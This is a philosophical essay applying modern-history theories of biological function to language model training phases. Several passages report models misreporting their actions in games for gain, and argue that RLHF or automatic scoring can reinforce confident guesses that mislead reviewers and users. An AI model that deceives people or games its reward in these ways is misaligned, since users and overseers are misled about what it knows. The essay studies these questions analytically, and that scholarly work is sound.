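# Modern-history theories of function and which phase of training fixes the function of a language model's outputs

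## Functions, deception without intent, and the phases of training

Modern-history theories of function, a family of views in the philosophy of biology, hold that a thing's function is whatever recent selection favoured it for doing. A trait can therefore lose one function and gain another while its appearance hardly changes. Philosophers developed these theories for hearts, feathers and alarm calls. The theories are also relevant to large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because developers train them in phases that reward different things. A model first learns to predict ordinary text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions, to give answers that human reviewers like, and often to pass automatic checks. Anyone who claims that a model's outputs have a function in this sense needs to explain which phase gave them that function.

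The account matters most for outputs that mislead. Researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, and some have borrowed a definition of deception from the study of animals that is based on functions rather than intentions.

### What a thing is for and what it merely does

The liver stores glycogen, a reserve of sugar, and in some animals it also houses parasitic worms called liver flukes. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that storing glycogen helps to explain why animals have livers, while housing flukes does not. Storing glycogen is a proper function of the liver, meaning something the liver is for rather than something it merely happens to do.

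Robert Cummins set out a looser notion of function in 1975. His method breaks a capacity of a whole system down into simpler capacities, and the function of each part is its contribution to the whole. An animal's capacity to feed breaks down into taking in food, chewing it, digesting it and absorbing the nutrients, and so on down to a membrane that lets some substance through. These causal-role functions are easy to find, because the capacity under study can be anything. The body has a capacity to die of fluke infestation, and housing flukes is a function of the liver relative to that capacity. Similarly, a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe can have the causal role of a one-way valve.

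Much research on the insides of language models studies causal roles. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network adds a particular vector to its internal state. It outputs "Warsaw" with this vector and "Poland" without it. The vector has a clear causal role in naming capitals, but that role leaves open what the answer "Warsaw" is for.

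According to the etiological theory, which goes back to papers by Larry Wright in the 1970s, an item's proper function is the past effect that explains, usually through selection, why items of its type exist. The philosopher Garson illustrates the theory's appeal with biologists' claim that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This seems to make an effect explain its own cause, but the theory explains today's stripes by their effect on earlier zebras. Those zebras' stripes deterred flies, and striped zebras outreproduced stripeless ones, so zebras have stripes now. The theory also allows for malfunction. A trait's history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function, so a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood. If "function" meant only whatever activity a structure permits, a crushed kneecap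 would not count as malfunctioning, only as no longer permitting the knee to extend.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later gave the idea its standard form. In Millikan's version, very roughly, an item has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier items, the properties it copies helped those items do F, and it exists because they did F. Neander tied the idea to biology. In her version, an organ's function is what earlier organs of its type did that helped ancestors reproduce and caused the underlying genotype to increase its share of the gene pool.

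Griffiths objects to the requirement that a trait must have become more common. Suppose a population consists entirely of Doves, animals that settle disputes by posturing and run from a real fight. Then Hawks arrive, which attack in earnest. Hawks spread while Doves are common, but they injure one another more as their numbers grow, and under suitable assumptions the mix settles at a stable ratio. Doves are now rarer than they were, yet they persist because they avoid injury, and avoiding injury is surely one function of Dove behaviour. Griffiths therefore asks only why the trait is still present. On his account, F is a proper function of a trait if and only if a selective explanation of the trait's current non-zero share of the population must cite F as part of the fitness that the trait confers. He also requires that the selection be recent. If this account is applied to language models,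 a phase of training could make some kind of answer rarer and still be the phase that gives it its function.

Intended use settles the function of many artifacts, but Griffiths shows that it does not settle everything, so we can't assume that a language model's output is for whatever its developer intended. People who make tools by trial and error may copy a well-balanced shape for generations without noticing that balance is what makes it work, yet balance is still the shape's function. Intention and selection can also give a trait different functions. Suppose that pigeon breeders favour long tails because they wrongly believe that a long tail makes the bird fly faster. The tail is for speed as a product of design, but as a product of selection it must be for something it really does, which is to fool breeders into thinking it useful. A developer who trains a model on people's approval runs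 a similar risk, since training may select outputs that fool people into thinking them useful.

### Deception without intent

The usual philosophical account of deception, on which deceiving someone means intending that they end up with a false belief, works badly for non-humans. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that come down to mate. Few people would deny that this is deception, but few would claim that the *Photuris* females intend the males to believe anything.

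Biologists have mostly replaced intentions with costs and benefits. In Brian Skyrms's influential version, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and if senders systematically gain from such signals while receivers lose. Misinformation has a precise meaning here. The information that a message m carries about a state q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ],

and the message misinforms if it lowers the probability of the state that actually holds or raises the probability of one that does not. If a flash raised the chance of a waiting mate from 0.1 to 0.8, it would carry three bits of information about a mate, and when the thing in the grass is a *Photuris*, those three bits point the wrong way.

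Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, accept that a definition has to separate deception from error, which is the work that the clauses about gain and loss do for Skyrms. They deny that gain and loss are the right tool. People tell white lies that help the listener, and some people will tell one at a small cost to themselves, and these are still lies. The authors admit that they could find no real animal counterparts, only imaginable ones. That weakens the case as biology, though the human examples are enough to show that deceiving and profiting can come apart. Their own definition has two conditions. A state M is deceptive if and only if:

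1. M has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of causing a failure to acquire a particular piece of information; and
2. M does lead to a misinformative state.

Functional deception is misleading a receiver as a matter of function, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. What separates it from error is mainly the requirement that misleading be the signal's function, as an example from capuchin monkeys shows. A low-ranking capuchin sometimes gives the predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant animals and leaves it more food. Another capuchin gives the alarm because it has mistaken something for a predator. Both calls spread the same falsehood. The mistaken call is only an error, since alarm calls exist because they have often warned of real predators. To call the food-stealing alarm deceptive, one has to show that it has a different function,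 derived either from the caller's intention or from a history in which false alarms benefited callers by being false. The sound of the call and the beliefs it produces in listeners can't settle whether it is deceptive.

The definition has since changed. Critics pointed out that a monarch butterfly raises the probability that a bird is looking at a viceroy, a similar butterfly that tastes just as bad. The monarch therefore counts as misinforming the bird on Skyrms's measure, although it deceives nobody. In response, Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, require that the deceptive item have the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by being a partial copy of some original. Hiding a truth is no longer enough. A lie fits the definition because it copies what an honest speaker would say. A language model's confident wrong answer also fits the copying requirement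 fairly well, since it has the form of an answer from somebody who knows. It remains open whether producing the false belief is the answer's function. For human speech, Artiga and Paternotte can take the function from the speaker's intention. For a language model, the hope was to avoid relying on intention, so the obvious place to look for the function is the model's training history.

Research on language models uses related definitions that leave out this history. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also adopt a functional account, but they count an output as deceptive when it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and being believed would serve the instructions in the prompt. They had 18 models play simple two-player games for points, with 144 trials in each condition. In the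 standard condition, the model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it before that player moved. All the models misreported their action in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when a false report could benefit them. This is good evidence that the behaviour responds to immediate incentives. However, the advantage comes from the game in the prompt, not from anything that explains why the model answers this way at all. By contrast, *Photuris* flashes keep the function of misleading even on a night when no male comes near and they deceive nobody.

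Taylor and Bergen also distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false information without that strategic fit. An etiological theorist cannot rule out deception just because the model doesn't know the truth. A stick insect's shape deceives birds even though the insect has no access to the truth about itself. Similarly, if training preserved some kind of false answer because it misled people, that answer would be deceptive even if the model didn't know it was false.

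*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that misleading behaviour in a new setting does not prove that the model came up with the strategy independently, since the training data or the prompt may have supplied it. The warning is sound, but a strategy's source is separate from its function. For example, a model may have picked up a turn of phrase from novels and kept it because reviewers liked it.

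### The confident guess

Suppose a user asks what year a little-known nineteenth-century bridge engineer was born. The model has no reliable information about him, but it replies that he was born in 1847, with no sign of doubt. The year is wrong, and the user believes it.

Nobody selected that sentence, which may never have occurred before. Any function it has comes from its output type, a repeatable kind of response with a history in training, much as a particular heart has its function as one of many hearts. But the sentence belongs to several types at once. It is a confident answer to a factual question, and most answers of that type may have persisted in training because they informed people. In that case, this one failed to perform its function, like the honest capuchin's false alarm. The sentence is also a confident guess, which the model gives in the same tone when it lacks the knowledge.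 Guesses may have their own training history, and they can hardly have persisted because they informed people. Judging the sentence by the broad type more or less guarantees that we will call it an error. The narrow type is the better test, provided that training could affect guesses differently from other answers. Where it could not, guesses have no separate history that could give them a different function.

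### What each phase rewards

Garson holds that trial-and-error learning can create functions. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father, and the habit strengthens for that reason, then the cry's function is to bring him. Whether training a network is similar enough to create functions too needs a separate argument.

In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model is shown stretches of text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each position is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. Williams argues that this stabilises a disposition to continue text in statistically likely ways. Likely continuations are often true, but the procedure does not penalise a likely continuation for being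 false. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still predict what people write as well as before. In the bridge engineer's case, a plausible year is a likely continuation of "was born in" because biographies usually give a year there.

Everything after pretraining is post-training, and it often starts with instruction tuning. The developer collects requests with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. The calculation can be the same as in pretraining, but the text to match is now an example of how an assistant should behave. Training rewards the model for matching the examples, so if they answer obscure questions briskly because their writers had looked up the facts, it rewards the brisk manner whether or not the model has the facts.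 Examples in which the assistant admits ignorance would instead reward the model for admitting ignorance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reviewers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and the language model then trains to score well. Williams thinks this changes what the model is doing. Reviewers may have to judge how helpful, honest and harmless a response is, so a false answer can now lose because it is false, and a model with this training can have the task of tracking the truth. That is right for falsehoods that reviewers catch, but when they miss one, the reward follows what they believed, as in the pigeon breeder's case. A reviewer who has no idea when the engineer was born may well prefer a precise date to an admission of ignorance.

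Other reinforcement learning replaces the reviewer with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a piece of code passes its tests. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, for example, the model needs a better than even chance of being right. Whether this kind of training favors guessing therefore depends on a scoring rule that users don't see.

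Developers also keep training models after release, or replace them with successors that have had further training. No single kind of reward is typical of these later updates. One might penalise unsupported dates, while another might reward a warmer tone and neither reward nor penalise guessing.

Each phase would therefore give the confident guess a different function. If pretraining fixes the function, the guess is for continuing text as such text usually continues, and the user's false belief is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. If instruction tuning fixes it, the guess is for matching the manner of a good assistant, and the false belief is again a by-product. If training with an automatic checker fixes it, the guess is for collecting the points given when a guess happens to be right, and there is no reader to mislead. RLHF is the phase that could make the guess deceptive. If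 reviewers preferred confident guesses because the guesses gave them the false impression that the model knew, then training reinforced the guesses for creating that impression, and Artiga and Paternotte's first condition holds. The second holds because the user believes the date 1847. A later update that penalised guessing might remove that function, or might only make guesses rarer, as the Hawks did the Doves. The model that gave the date may have gone through all these phases.

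## The modern-history definition of function

A language model trained in several phases has several histories of selection. An etiological theory that counted all of them would assign a confident guess every function it had acquired in any phase. Modern-history theories avoid this by counting only recent selection. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths developed such definitions in the early 1990s. Their definitions give the same result for most traits but differ on useful traits that had no rivals during the relevant period, and some habits of language models may be traits of this kind.

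### Godfrey-Smith's five conditions

Godfrey-Smith published his definition in 1994, and Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes it in full. Let m be a particular item, such as one zebra's heart. The function of m is to do F if and only if:

1. m belongs to a family of items, T;
2. the members of T are components of biologically real systems of some type S;
3. the members of T copy a property, or a cluster of properties, C, from one another;
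4. items like m exist now partly because earlier members of T succeeded under selection in the recent past, and they succeeded by adding to the fitness of S systems; and
5. selection favoured the members of T because they did F, which they did through having C.

In the zebra's case, T is the family of hearts this one belongs to, S is the zebra, C is the arrangement of muscle and valves that each heart inherits, and F is pumping blood. Fitness is an animal's capacity to survive and reproduce, relative to the rest of its population. Hearts that pumped well added to fitness, which is partly why hearts still exist. Hearts also thump, but no zebra left more offspring because its heart thumped, so thumping fails the last condition.

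Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, uses a counterexample adapted from Boorse to motivate the requirement of a family that copies its properties. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and if it didn't, the current would wash the small rock away. The small rock is therefore there because it holds up the large one. Larry Wright's original formula requires only that a thing be there because of what it does, so holding up the large rock would be the small rock's function. The family requirement blocks this result, because the small rock is not a copy of earlier rocks that held things up.

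Dretske argued that learning can give a state inside an animal the function of indicating something, if learning puts the state in control of a movement because it indicates that thing. Wright's formula covers this case easily, but Godfrey-Smith admits that a definition requiring a line of copies has trouble with it, since the state may have no ancestors that did the same job. Language models also get their habits from something like learning, so the definition has the same trouble with them.

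The definition also requires that the item add to the fitness of the system that contains it. Griffiths mentions genes that subvert cell division so that they end up in more than their share of the sex cells. In house mice, one such gene survives even though it is disastrous for any mouse that inherits two copies. Subverting cell division explains why the gene persists, but it doesn't benefit the mouse, so it is not a function that the gene has as a component of a mouse. Griffiths's definition is more permissive. It also refers to a type of system, but it allows the gene itself to be the system, and relative to the gene, subverting cell division has a function.

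Griffiths treats the galls on oak trees in the same way. A gall grows out of the tree, but selection on the genes of gall wasps produced it, so it has a function for the wasp and none for the oak. Karen Neander objected that this view counts strange cases as functions, such as an animal's food having the function of feeding the animal. Griffiths accepts the result, because he sees no way to exclude the food without also excluding the discarded shell that protects a hermit crab. His version of the theory fits a language model's answer better, because the answer appears outside the network that produced it and so resembles a gall more than a heart.

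### Why old selection does not count

Many traits seem to have started out doing something else. Some biologists think feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, although others still hold that flight came first. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Some eels stun their prey with electric organs that may have begun as organs for sensing it, and the neurotransmitters in our brains may once have carried signals between individuals. Schwartz takes these examples from Godfrey-Smith and draws two lessons from them. We often don't know which effect of a trait selection first favoured, and even if we did, that effect might well be the wrong one to call its function. Recent selection is more likely to have favoured the effect that biologists now call the function.

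The examples refute the view that a trait's function is its first use. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) point out in *Sex and Death* that the use of feathers in flight is as relevant as their earlier use in thermoregulation to explaining why there are so many feathers. But the examples are weaker against Ruth Millikan's theory, which counts past selection whenever it happened. Feathers suit flight far too well for luck, so selection must have favoured them for flight at some time, and Millikan's theory correctly counts flight as their function. On her theory, however, a trait never loses a function, and to show that this is a fault we need an example of a trait whose old use has lapsed.

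Another argument against etiological theories is that they seem to conflate function with evolutionary history, which behavioural biologists take care to keep apart. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four things we might mean when we ask why an animal behaves as it does: what mechanism causes the behaviour, what its current function is, how it evolved, or how it develops in the individual.

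Some philosophers concluded that a theory of function must be forward-looking. On Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, a trait's functions derive from its present propensity to succeed under selection, whatever its past. Godfrey-Smith thinks it better to keep defining functions by past selection, but to use only recent selection. An evolutionary explanation then covers how a trait became established, while a functional explanation covers what has maintained it lately, and the two may cite different effects. This restores a distinction between function and history. It also keeps the etiological theory's appeal, because what has maintained a trait helps explain why it exists now, whereas a propensity to succeed in the future does not.

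Schwartz concedes that this distinction is not particularly impressive, since functional explanations are a subset of evolutionary ones, but he doubts that biology needs anything more robust. That seems fair, but the argument then shows only that a modern-history theory is compatible with the way biologists talk, and other theories might be compatible with it too.

The strongest argument comes from traits that have stopped being useful. In many groups of animals, cave-dwelling populations have smaller, simpler and less effective eyes than their relatives above ground. Growing eyes takes energy, so once they bring no benefit, animals that put less energy into them do better and the eyes dwindle. Biologists call this regressive evolution. Selection favoured eyes in these animals' distant ancestors because eyes let them see. If the date of that selection made no difference, the remnants would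 still have the function of seeing, and every animal in the cave would count as having defective eyes. Biologists instead treat such remnants as standard examples of traits without a function. A theory that ignores when selection happened is therefore wrong about these eyes, and limiting it to recent selection corrects the error.

### How recent is recent

Godfrey-Smith's definition leaves "the recent past" unexplained. Griffiths bases a measure of it on the idea of a vestige, a trait that is no longer useful.

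A diseased eye that sees nothing still has the function of seeing, and a heart in cardiac arrest still has its function too, so he can't define a vestige simply as a trait that no longer performs its function. Functions also shouldn't come and go with every temporary change in the environment, as if the eyes of Arctic animals lost their function each winter and regained it in spring. Shrinkage isn't an adequate test either, because selection can't shrink a useless trait unless smaller variants appear, and without them the trait can stay at full size for a long time.

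Griffiths' solution is to define an evolutionarily significant period for each trait. This is a period long enough that, given the mutation rate of the genes that control the trait and the size of the population, we would expect enough variants to have arisen for the trait to decay significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness. The length of the period therefore differs between traits and populations.

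Some simplified arithmetic shows how much it can vary. Suppose that N animals are born in each generation, that each has a chance μ of carrying a new variant of the trait, and that decay needs about K variants to work on. Leaving aside the time that variants take to spread, the period in generations is

t = K / (Nμ).

If K is 100 and μ is 1 in 100,000, a population with 10,000 births per generation produces one variant every ten generations, so its period is 1,000 generations. A population with a million births per generation produces ten variants per generation, so its period is 10 generations. If both populations moved into caves 500 generations ago, the large one has been in the dark for fifty of its periods and the small one for half of one. Sight is therefore no longer a function of the eyes in the large population, but it still is in the small one. This would be true even if, by chance,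 the eyes in both populations still looked the same. Griffiths welcomes the result that a trait can be a vestige in one population and not in another, which he thinks matches how biologists use the word.

Griffiths calls a trait a vestige relative to F if it has not contributed to fitness by doing F for an evolutionarily significant period. It is a vestige outright, or "simpliciter", if it is a vestige relative to every function it used to have. A proximal selective explanation is one that involves selection during the last evolutionarily significant period, or would have involved it if the mutation rate had not fallen below expectation. Griffiths adds "proximal" to his account of function, so a trait's function must come from a proximal selective explanation of its current share of the population.

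The human appendix shows the effect of adding "proximal" to the definition. Selection may well explain why we have an appendix, since it was presumably an adaptation in some distant ancestor. But that selection happened too long ago to be proximal, so Griffiths would say that the appendix once had a function but no longer does.

For a language model, the corresponding measure would be the amount of training, because the number of months since pretraining is not very informative. We would need to know how often the model had a chance to answer differently during later training, and whether unrewarded answers would have become rare by now.

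### Losing one function and keeping another

A vestigial trait does not have to shrink or disappear, because a newer function can maintain it after the old one is lost. Griffiths uses an example from Charles Darwin. In certain primates, baring the teeth evolved as a preparation for attack, since an animal about to bite must move its lips out of the way. Because other animals could learn something from seeing this, tooth-baring also acquired the function of expressing anger. In humans, only that later function remains.

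Tooth-baring first had the function of preparing for attack, then also functioned as a signal, and later functioned only as a signal. In humans it is a vestige relative to preparing for attack, but not outright, because it has recently been useful as a signal. This is why Griffiths defines vestiges relative to a particular function. If he had asked only whether the trait as a whole was still useful, he would have had to say yes, and preparing for attack would still have counted as one of its functions.

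Examining the trait more closely would not reveal the change in function. Selection for signalling maintains the same lip movement that selection for biting once produced. This is maintenance selection, which keeps an established trait in place by removing worse variants. It leaves little visible evidence when it succeeds, and even less when it replaces selection for something else. A model's confident tone could have a similar history. It might first have matched the tone of reference books and later have survived because reviewers trusted it, with hardly any change in the wording.

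### Gaining a function while becoming rarer

Griffiths used the example of Doves, which run from real fights, and Hawks, which don't, to argue that a trait can acquire a function while its share of the population falls. *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Okasha 2022) gives the standard form of the game behind the example, which shows why. Animals meet in random pairs to contest a resource worth V, and the harm from a fight is C, which is greater than V. When two Hawks fight, each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If, for illustration, V = 2 and C = 8, the payoffs are as follows.

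| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk gets 2 − 5p on average and a Dove gets 1 − p. A single Hawk among Doves gets twice what they get, so Hawks spread. At p = 1/4 both types get 0.75, and above that Doves do better, so the Doves' share falls from the whole population to three-quarters and settles there. In general, the share of Hawks settles at p = V/C.

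If Doves could not escape unhurt, a Dove who met a Hawk would also get −3. Doves would then average 1 − 4p, which is less than the Hawks' 2 − 5p at every mix, so the Doves would die out. Avoiding injury therefore keeps the share of Doves above zero, even though that share has only fallen since the Hawks arrived.

Griffiths considers two ways Neander could defend her definition, which, as he quotes it, requires the genotype to have increased its share of the gene pool. She could count the increase that occurred when the trait first appeared and spread from a few individuals to many. But the appendix once spread too, so she could no longer distinguish working traits from vestiges, as she wants to. She could instead count the most recent increase, but that would miss any function the trait acquired later without becoming more common, as with the Doves. Tooth-baring may be another such case,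 since nothing suggests that it became more common when it began to express anger.

It is less clear that the objection applies to the definition Neander published. Schwartz quotes the same definition from Neander's 1991 paper with a different ending, in which the effect caused the genotype "to be selected by natural selection". If selection can maintain the level of a trait as well as raise it, the Doves are not a counterexample to that wording.

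Gouldian finches in northern Australia resemble the Hawks and Doves. Red-headed finches have raised testosterone and fight for nesting cavities, while black-headed finches fight less and raise larger broods. Black-headed finches outnumber red-headed ones by roughly three to one. Christie and colleagues, whose 2022 critique prompted Okasha's paper, agree that raised testosterone has the function of defeating rivals for nests. They object that this function does not explain why a quarter of the birds have the trait. To explain that, we also need to know that each type does better when it is rare.

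Okasha accepts the point but denies that it is a serious problem, because citing a function never fully explains a trait. Even in the simplest cases, we would also need to know the trait's genetic basis and the alternatives open to selection. The function need only be a necessary part of the explanation. Griffiths' definition fits this reply well, because on that definition the function only has to help explain why the trait's share is not zero.

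Okasha finds a more awkward complication when each animal can play both Hawk and Dove. Suppose that every animal inherits a probability of playing Hawk, and that selection brings this probability to V/C in all of them. An animal that plays Hawk today might descend only from animals that happened always to play Dove. It inherited the probability from them, but playing Hawk did nothing for them. Okasha's remedy is to look for the function in what playing Hawk did across the ancestral population, rather than only among the animal's own ancestors. He argues that the theory needs this change anyway, because the same problem arises with other traits. Young water fleas of some species, for example, grow teeth on their necks only when they detect chemicals from predators, so a flea with neck-teeth may be the first in its line to grow them.

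This complication arises routinely in language models. A model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same model may output a guess at the bridge engineer's year of birth on one occasion and "I don't know" on the next. On Okasha's amended theory, a guess can have a function because of what guesses did in training, even if nothing determined that the model would guess this time.

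He is more pessimistic about populations that never settle. Male side-blotched lizards in parts of California come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and defend large territories, blue-throated males defend smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and mate secretly in other males' territories. Yellow beats orange, blue beats yellow and orange beats blue, so each type repeatedly becomes common and then rare. The theory gives all three strategies functions, since each one does well at some point in the cycle. Okasha thinks this is a mistake, because at any given time most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is making rarer. Requiring a strategy to be useful at present wouldn't help, because its function would then come and go with the cycle.

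Griffiths' definition at least offers a remedy for the flicker. If the evolutionarily significant period is longer than one full cycle, it always includes a time when each strategy did well, so each strategy keeps its function. Okasha would reply that the strategy shouldn't have a function at all. But orange males would soon die out if they did not win territories whenever blue males were common, and that seems a good enough reason to say what their aggression is for. There may be a parallel in models whose developers reward bold answers in one update and cautious answers in the next.

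### When no rivals appeared

Natural selection acts only when a population contains variants to select between. Suppose that a population of fish living in sunlit water has, by chance, had no mutations affecting its eyes for an evolutionarily significant period. The fish use their eyes to find food every day, but no fish with worse eyes has appeared for selection to remove.

On Godfrey-Smith's definition, these eyes have lost the function of seeing. His fourth condition requires that earlier eyes actually succeeded under selection in the recent past, and during the lucky period they had no competition. Griffiths concludes that the eyes still have this function, because of the clause in his definition about what would have happened. If mutations had arrived at the expected rate, selection would have removed the fish that saw badly. He credits Neander with pointing out that he needed the clause.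 Schwartz describes the resulting definition as slightly more liberal than Godfrey-Smith's.

Griffiths also discounts luck in the other direction. If a cave population happens to have no mutations affecting its eyes for just as long, the eyes stay intact, but he still counts them as vestiges because we would expect useless eyes to have decayed by then. In both populations, he asks what ordinary variation would have led to.

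The clause covers only a chance shortage of variants, though, not a trait that seldom varies in any case. Rare variation instead lengthens the evolutionarily significant period. In the formula above, t grows as μ shrinks, so if variants almost never arise, very old selection still counts as recent. Functions of traits that hardly vary are therefore slow to lapse on Griffiths' account. On Godfrey-Smith's account they may lapse as soon as actual selection is no longer recent, which makes his account more vulnerable to the worry that many useful traits persist without recent selection.

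The same disagreement can arise over the confident guess. Suppose that reviewers in RLHF would have preferred a confident date to an admission of ignorance, but the model never admitted ignorance during that phase, so they never compared the two. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, RLHF did not select the guess over an admission of ignorance, so it gave the guess no function on that basis. On Griffiths' definition, the answer depends on how often such a model should have been expected to admit ignorance. If it should have done so often, and never did only by a fluke, RLHF can still give the guess the function of impressing reviewers. If it should hardly ever have done so, the recent past extends back into instruction tuning or even pretraining, and the guess may still have whatever function it had then.

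## Traits kept without recent selection

Many organs resemble a confident guess that was never compared with an alternative during RLHF. They help the organism every day, but there may have been no worse version for selection to eliminate for a very long time. Schwartz used such cases to object to modern-history theories. If he is right, restricting function to recent selection excludes too much. The restriction rightly denies a function to the vestigial eyes of cave animals, but it also denies functions to organs that work well.

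### Schwartz's objection

The objection runs as follows:

1. On a modern-history theory, a trait has the function F only if selection recently favoured it for doing F.
2. Selection favours a trait for doing F only when individuals differ in the trait, their offspring inherit the difference, and those with the trait survive or reproduce better because it does F.
3. A trait can remain useful by doing F for a long time without all of this holding. Heritable variants may not appear, or they may die out for reasons that have nothing to do with F.
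4. Modern-history theories therefore deny F to some traits that plainly have it, and biologists can seldom tell which traits these are.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, a claim about biology. Schwartz points out that selection can use up the variation it needs. Besides removing bad variants, it can favour genetic arrangements that make an important trait develop normally despite mutations, a process called canalisation. Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the more a trait mattered to fitness, the less it varied. This is awkward for modern-history theories, because the traits with the most obvious functions may have had the least heritable variation for selection to act on recently. But Schwartz admits that nobody knows how often canalisation removes heritable variation altogether. Feathers depend on so many genes that some birds must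 have hatched recently with poor feathers.

Even when selection removes poor feathers, it may do so for reasons unrelated to flight. Suppose a mutation gives a chick feathers that would make it a slightly worse flier. If those feathers also hold less heat, the chick may die of cold before it ever tries to fly. Or the same mutation may damage some other tissue and kill the chick that way. In both cases the better feathers stay universal and still keep adult birds alive by letting them fly, but the worse feathers were not removed because of their effect on flight.

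Schwartz's real example is a mouse gene called Syk. Researchers believed it was crucial to the development of B cells, which are part of the immune system, so they bred mice without a working copy. Most of the mice died before birth or just after it, apparently because the gene also has a role in forming blood vessels. Mice that die this early don't live long enough for a weak immune system to affect their survival, so selection may be keeping the gene only for its role in blood vessels. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it disabled the gene completely. A milder mutation might weaken the B cells but leave the blood vessels intact, and selection could then act on the gene's immune role.

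In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Godfrey-Smith accepts that many claims about functions will turn out false if traits persist mainly through inertia. He thinks anyone who wants functions to explain why traits exist has to run this risk. Schwartz replies that all etiological theories run some risk of this kind, but that counting only recent selection greatly increases it, because useful traits that selection has never favoured for their use are much rarer than those it has not favoured lately. He adds that biologists use functions to classify organs, and that they could almost never be confident that something was a heart if they first had to know that selection had recently favoured it for pumping blood.

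The complaint about knowledge seems to me the weaker half of the objection, because people can apply a term reliably without being able to check its definition. Jewellers recognised gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. The complaint also applies to Schwartz's own theory. Amundson and Lauder (1994) hold that it is virtually impossible to identify past selection on a particular structure, and they use this against every theory that defines functions by selection, whether recent or ancient. The more serious problem is that some functions would really vanish.

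### Whether Griffiths' clause escapes

Griffiths would amend step 1 by adding his clause about what selection would have done if mutations had occurred at the expected rate. This covers cases where, by chance, no mutations occurred.

With canalisation, mutations arise at the normal rate but don't change the trait. This isn't a problem for Griffiths's theory either, because his evolutionarily significant period is longer when variants are rare.

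The clause does not help when variants do arise but die for some reason other than losing the function in question. In the chick example, the mutation rate has not fallen below expectation, so the clause does not apply. Griffiths could answer that many different variants should arise over a whole period, and that some would impair only flight. That is plausible for feathers, but for a single gene such as Syk, it depends on whether any mutation can damage one of the gene's roles without damaging the other. If none can, Griffiths has to say that the gene is only for blood vessels.

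### The population of tasters

Karen Neander doubted that the problem of missing variation ever arises in practice. She argued that mutations continue after a trait becomes universal, so a long period with no variation will almost never occur. Kraemer (2014), in *Revisiting recent etiological theories of functions*, thinks Schwartz conceded this point too easily and constructs a case to show that such a period is realistic.

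Some people find a chemical called PTC bitter and others barely taste it, mostly because of differences in one gene. PTC does not occur in nature, but it resembles compounds in cabbage and broccoli that can poison the thyroid gland of anyone who gets too little iodine. Tasting the bitterness therefore seems to protect people in places with little iodine. Kraemer imagines a group of 1,000 people in such a place, where hardly anyone moves in and selection has already made the taster version of the gene universal. The ability to taste these compounds still protects everyone's thyroid, and Kraemer sees no reason why biologists would stop calling this protection the ability's function once everyone had it.

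He then estimates how often mutation would produce a harmful variant. The gene is 1,002 DNA letters long. One estimate puts the mutation rate at 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, counting both of a person's copies. About two-thirds of mutations in the gene would change the protein, and he assumes that 72% of those would affect fitness. The expected number of harmful variants per generation is therefore

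2.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,002 × 2/3 × 0.72 × 1,000 ≈ 0.01.

Kraemer estimates that a relevant variant appears once every 96 generations, or about 2,400 years. Using a lower mutation rate, he gets 770 generations, or 19,250 years, although this seems to count only one copy of the gene per person, and counting both would halve the wait. Selection might have nothing to act on for even longer, because a variant's carrier may have no children or may pass on the other copy. Kraemer says that nobody has documented a population in which this happened, and that he left out some kinds of mutation. His estimates are good enough to answer Neander, since they show that a small population can easily go thousands of years without a relevant variant.

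This puts Godfrey-Smith in a dilemma. If "recent" covers less than thousands of years, tasting has lost its function in this population. If it covers that long, traits that have been useless for thousands of years may keep functions they should have lost. Godfrey-Smith set no length of time and said only that the relevance of selection fades, so he could let "recent" reach further back for traits that are still useful. Kraemer calls that ad hoc, because whether a trait is useful now has no bearing on how long ago counts as recent. It would also amount to adding a separate requirement of usefulness, as Schwartz proposes.

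Kraemer believes that the case refutes Griffiths too, but here he leaves out the clause about what would have happened. He also overlooks that the period is longer when variants are rare. If a useless trait needs about 100 variants to decay, as in the earlier arithmetic, this population's evolutionarily significant period is 9,600 generations, or 240,000 years. The selection that made tasting universal falls well within that period, so tasting keeps its function.

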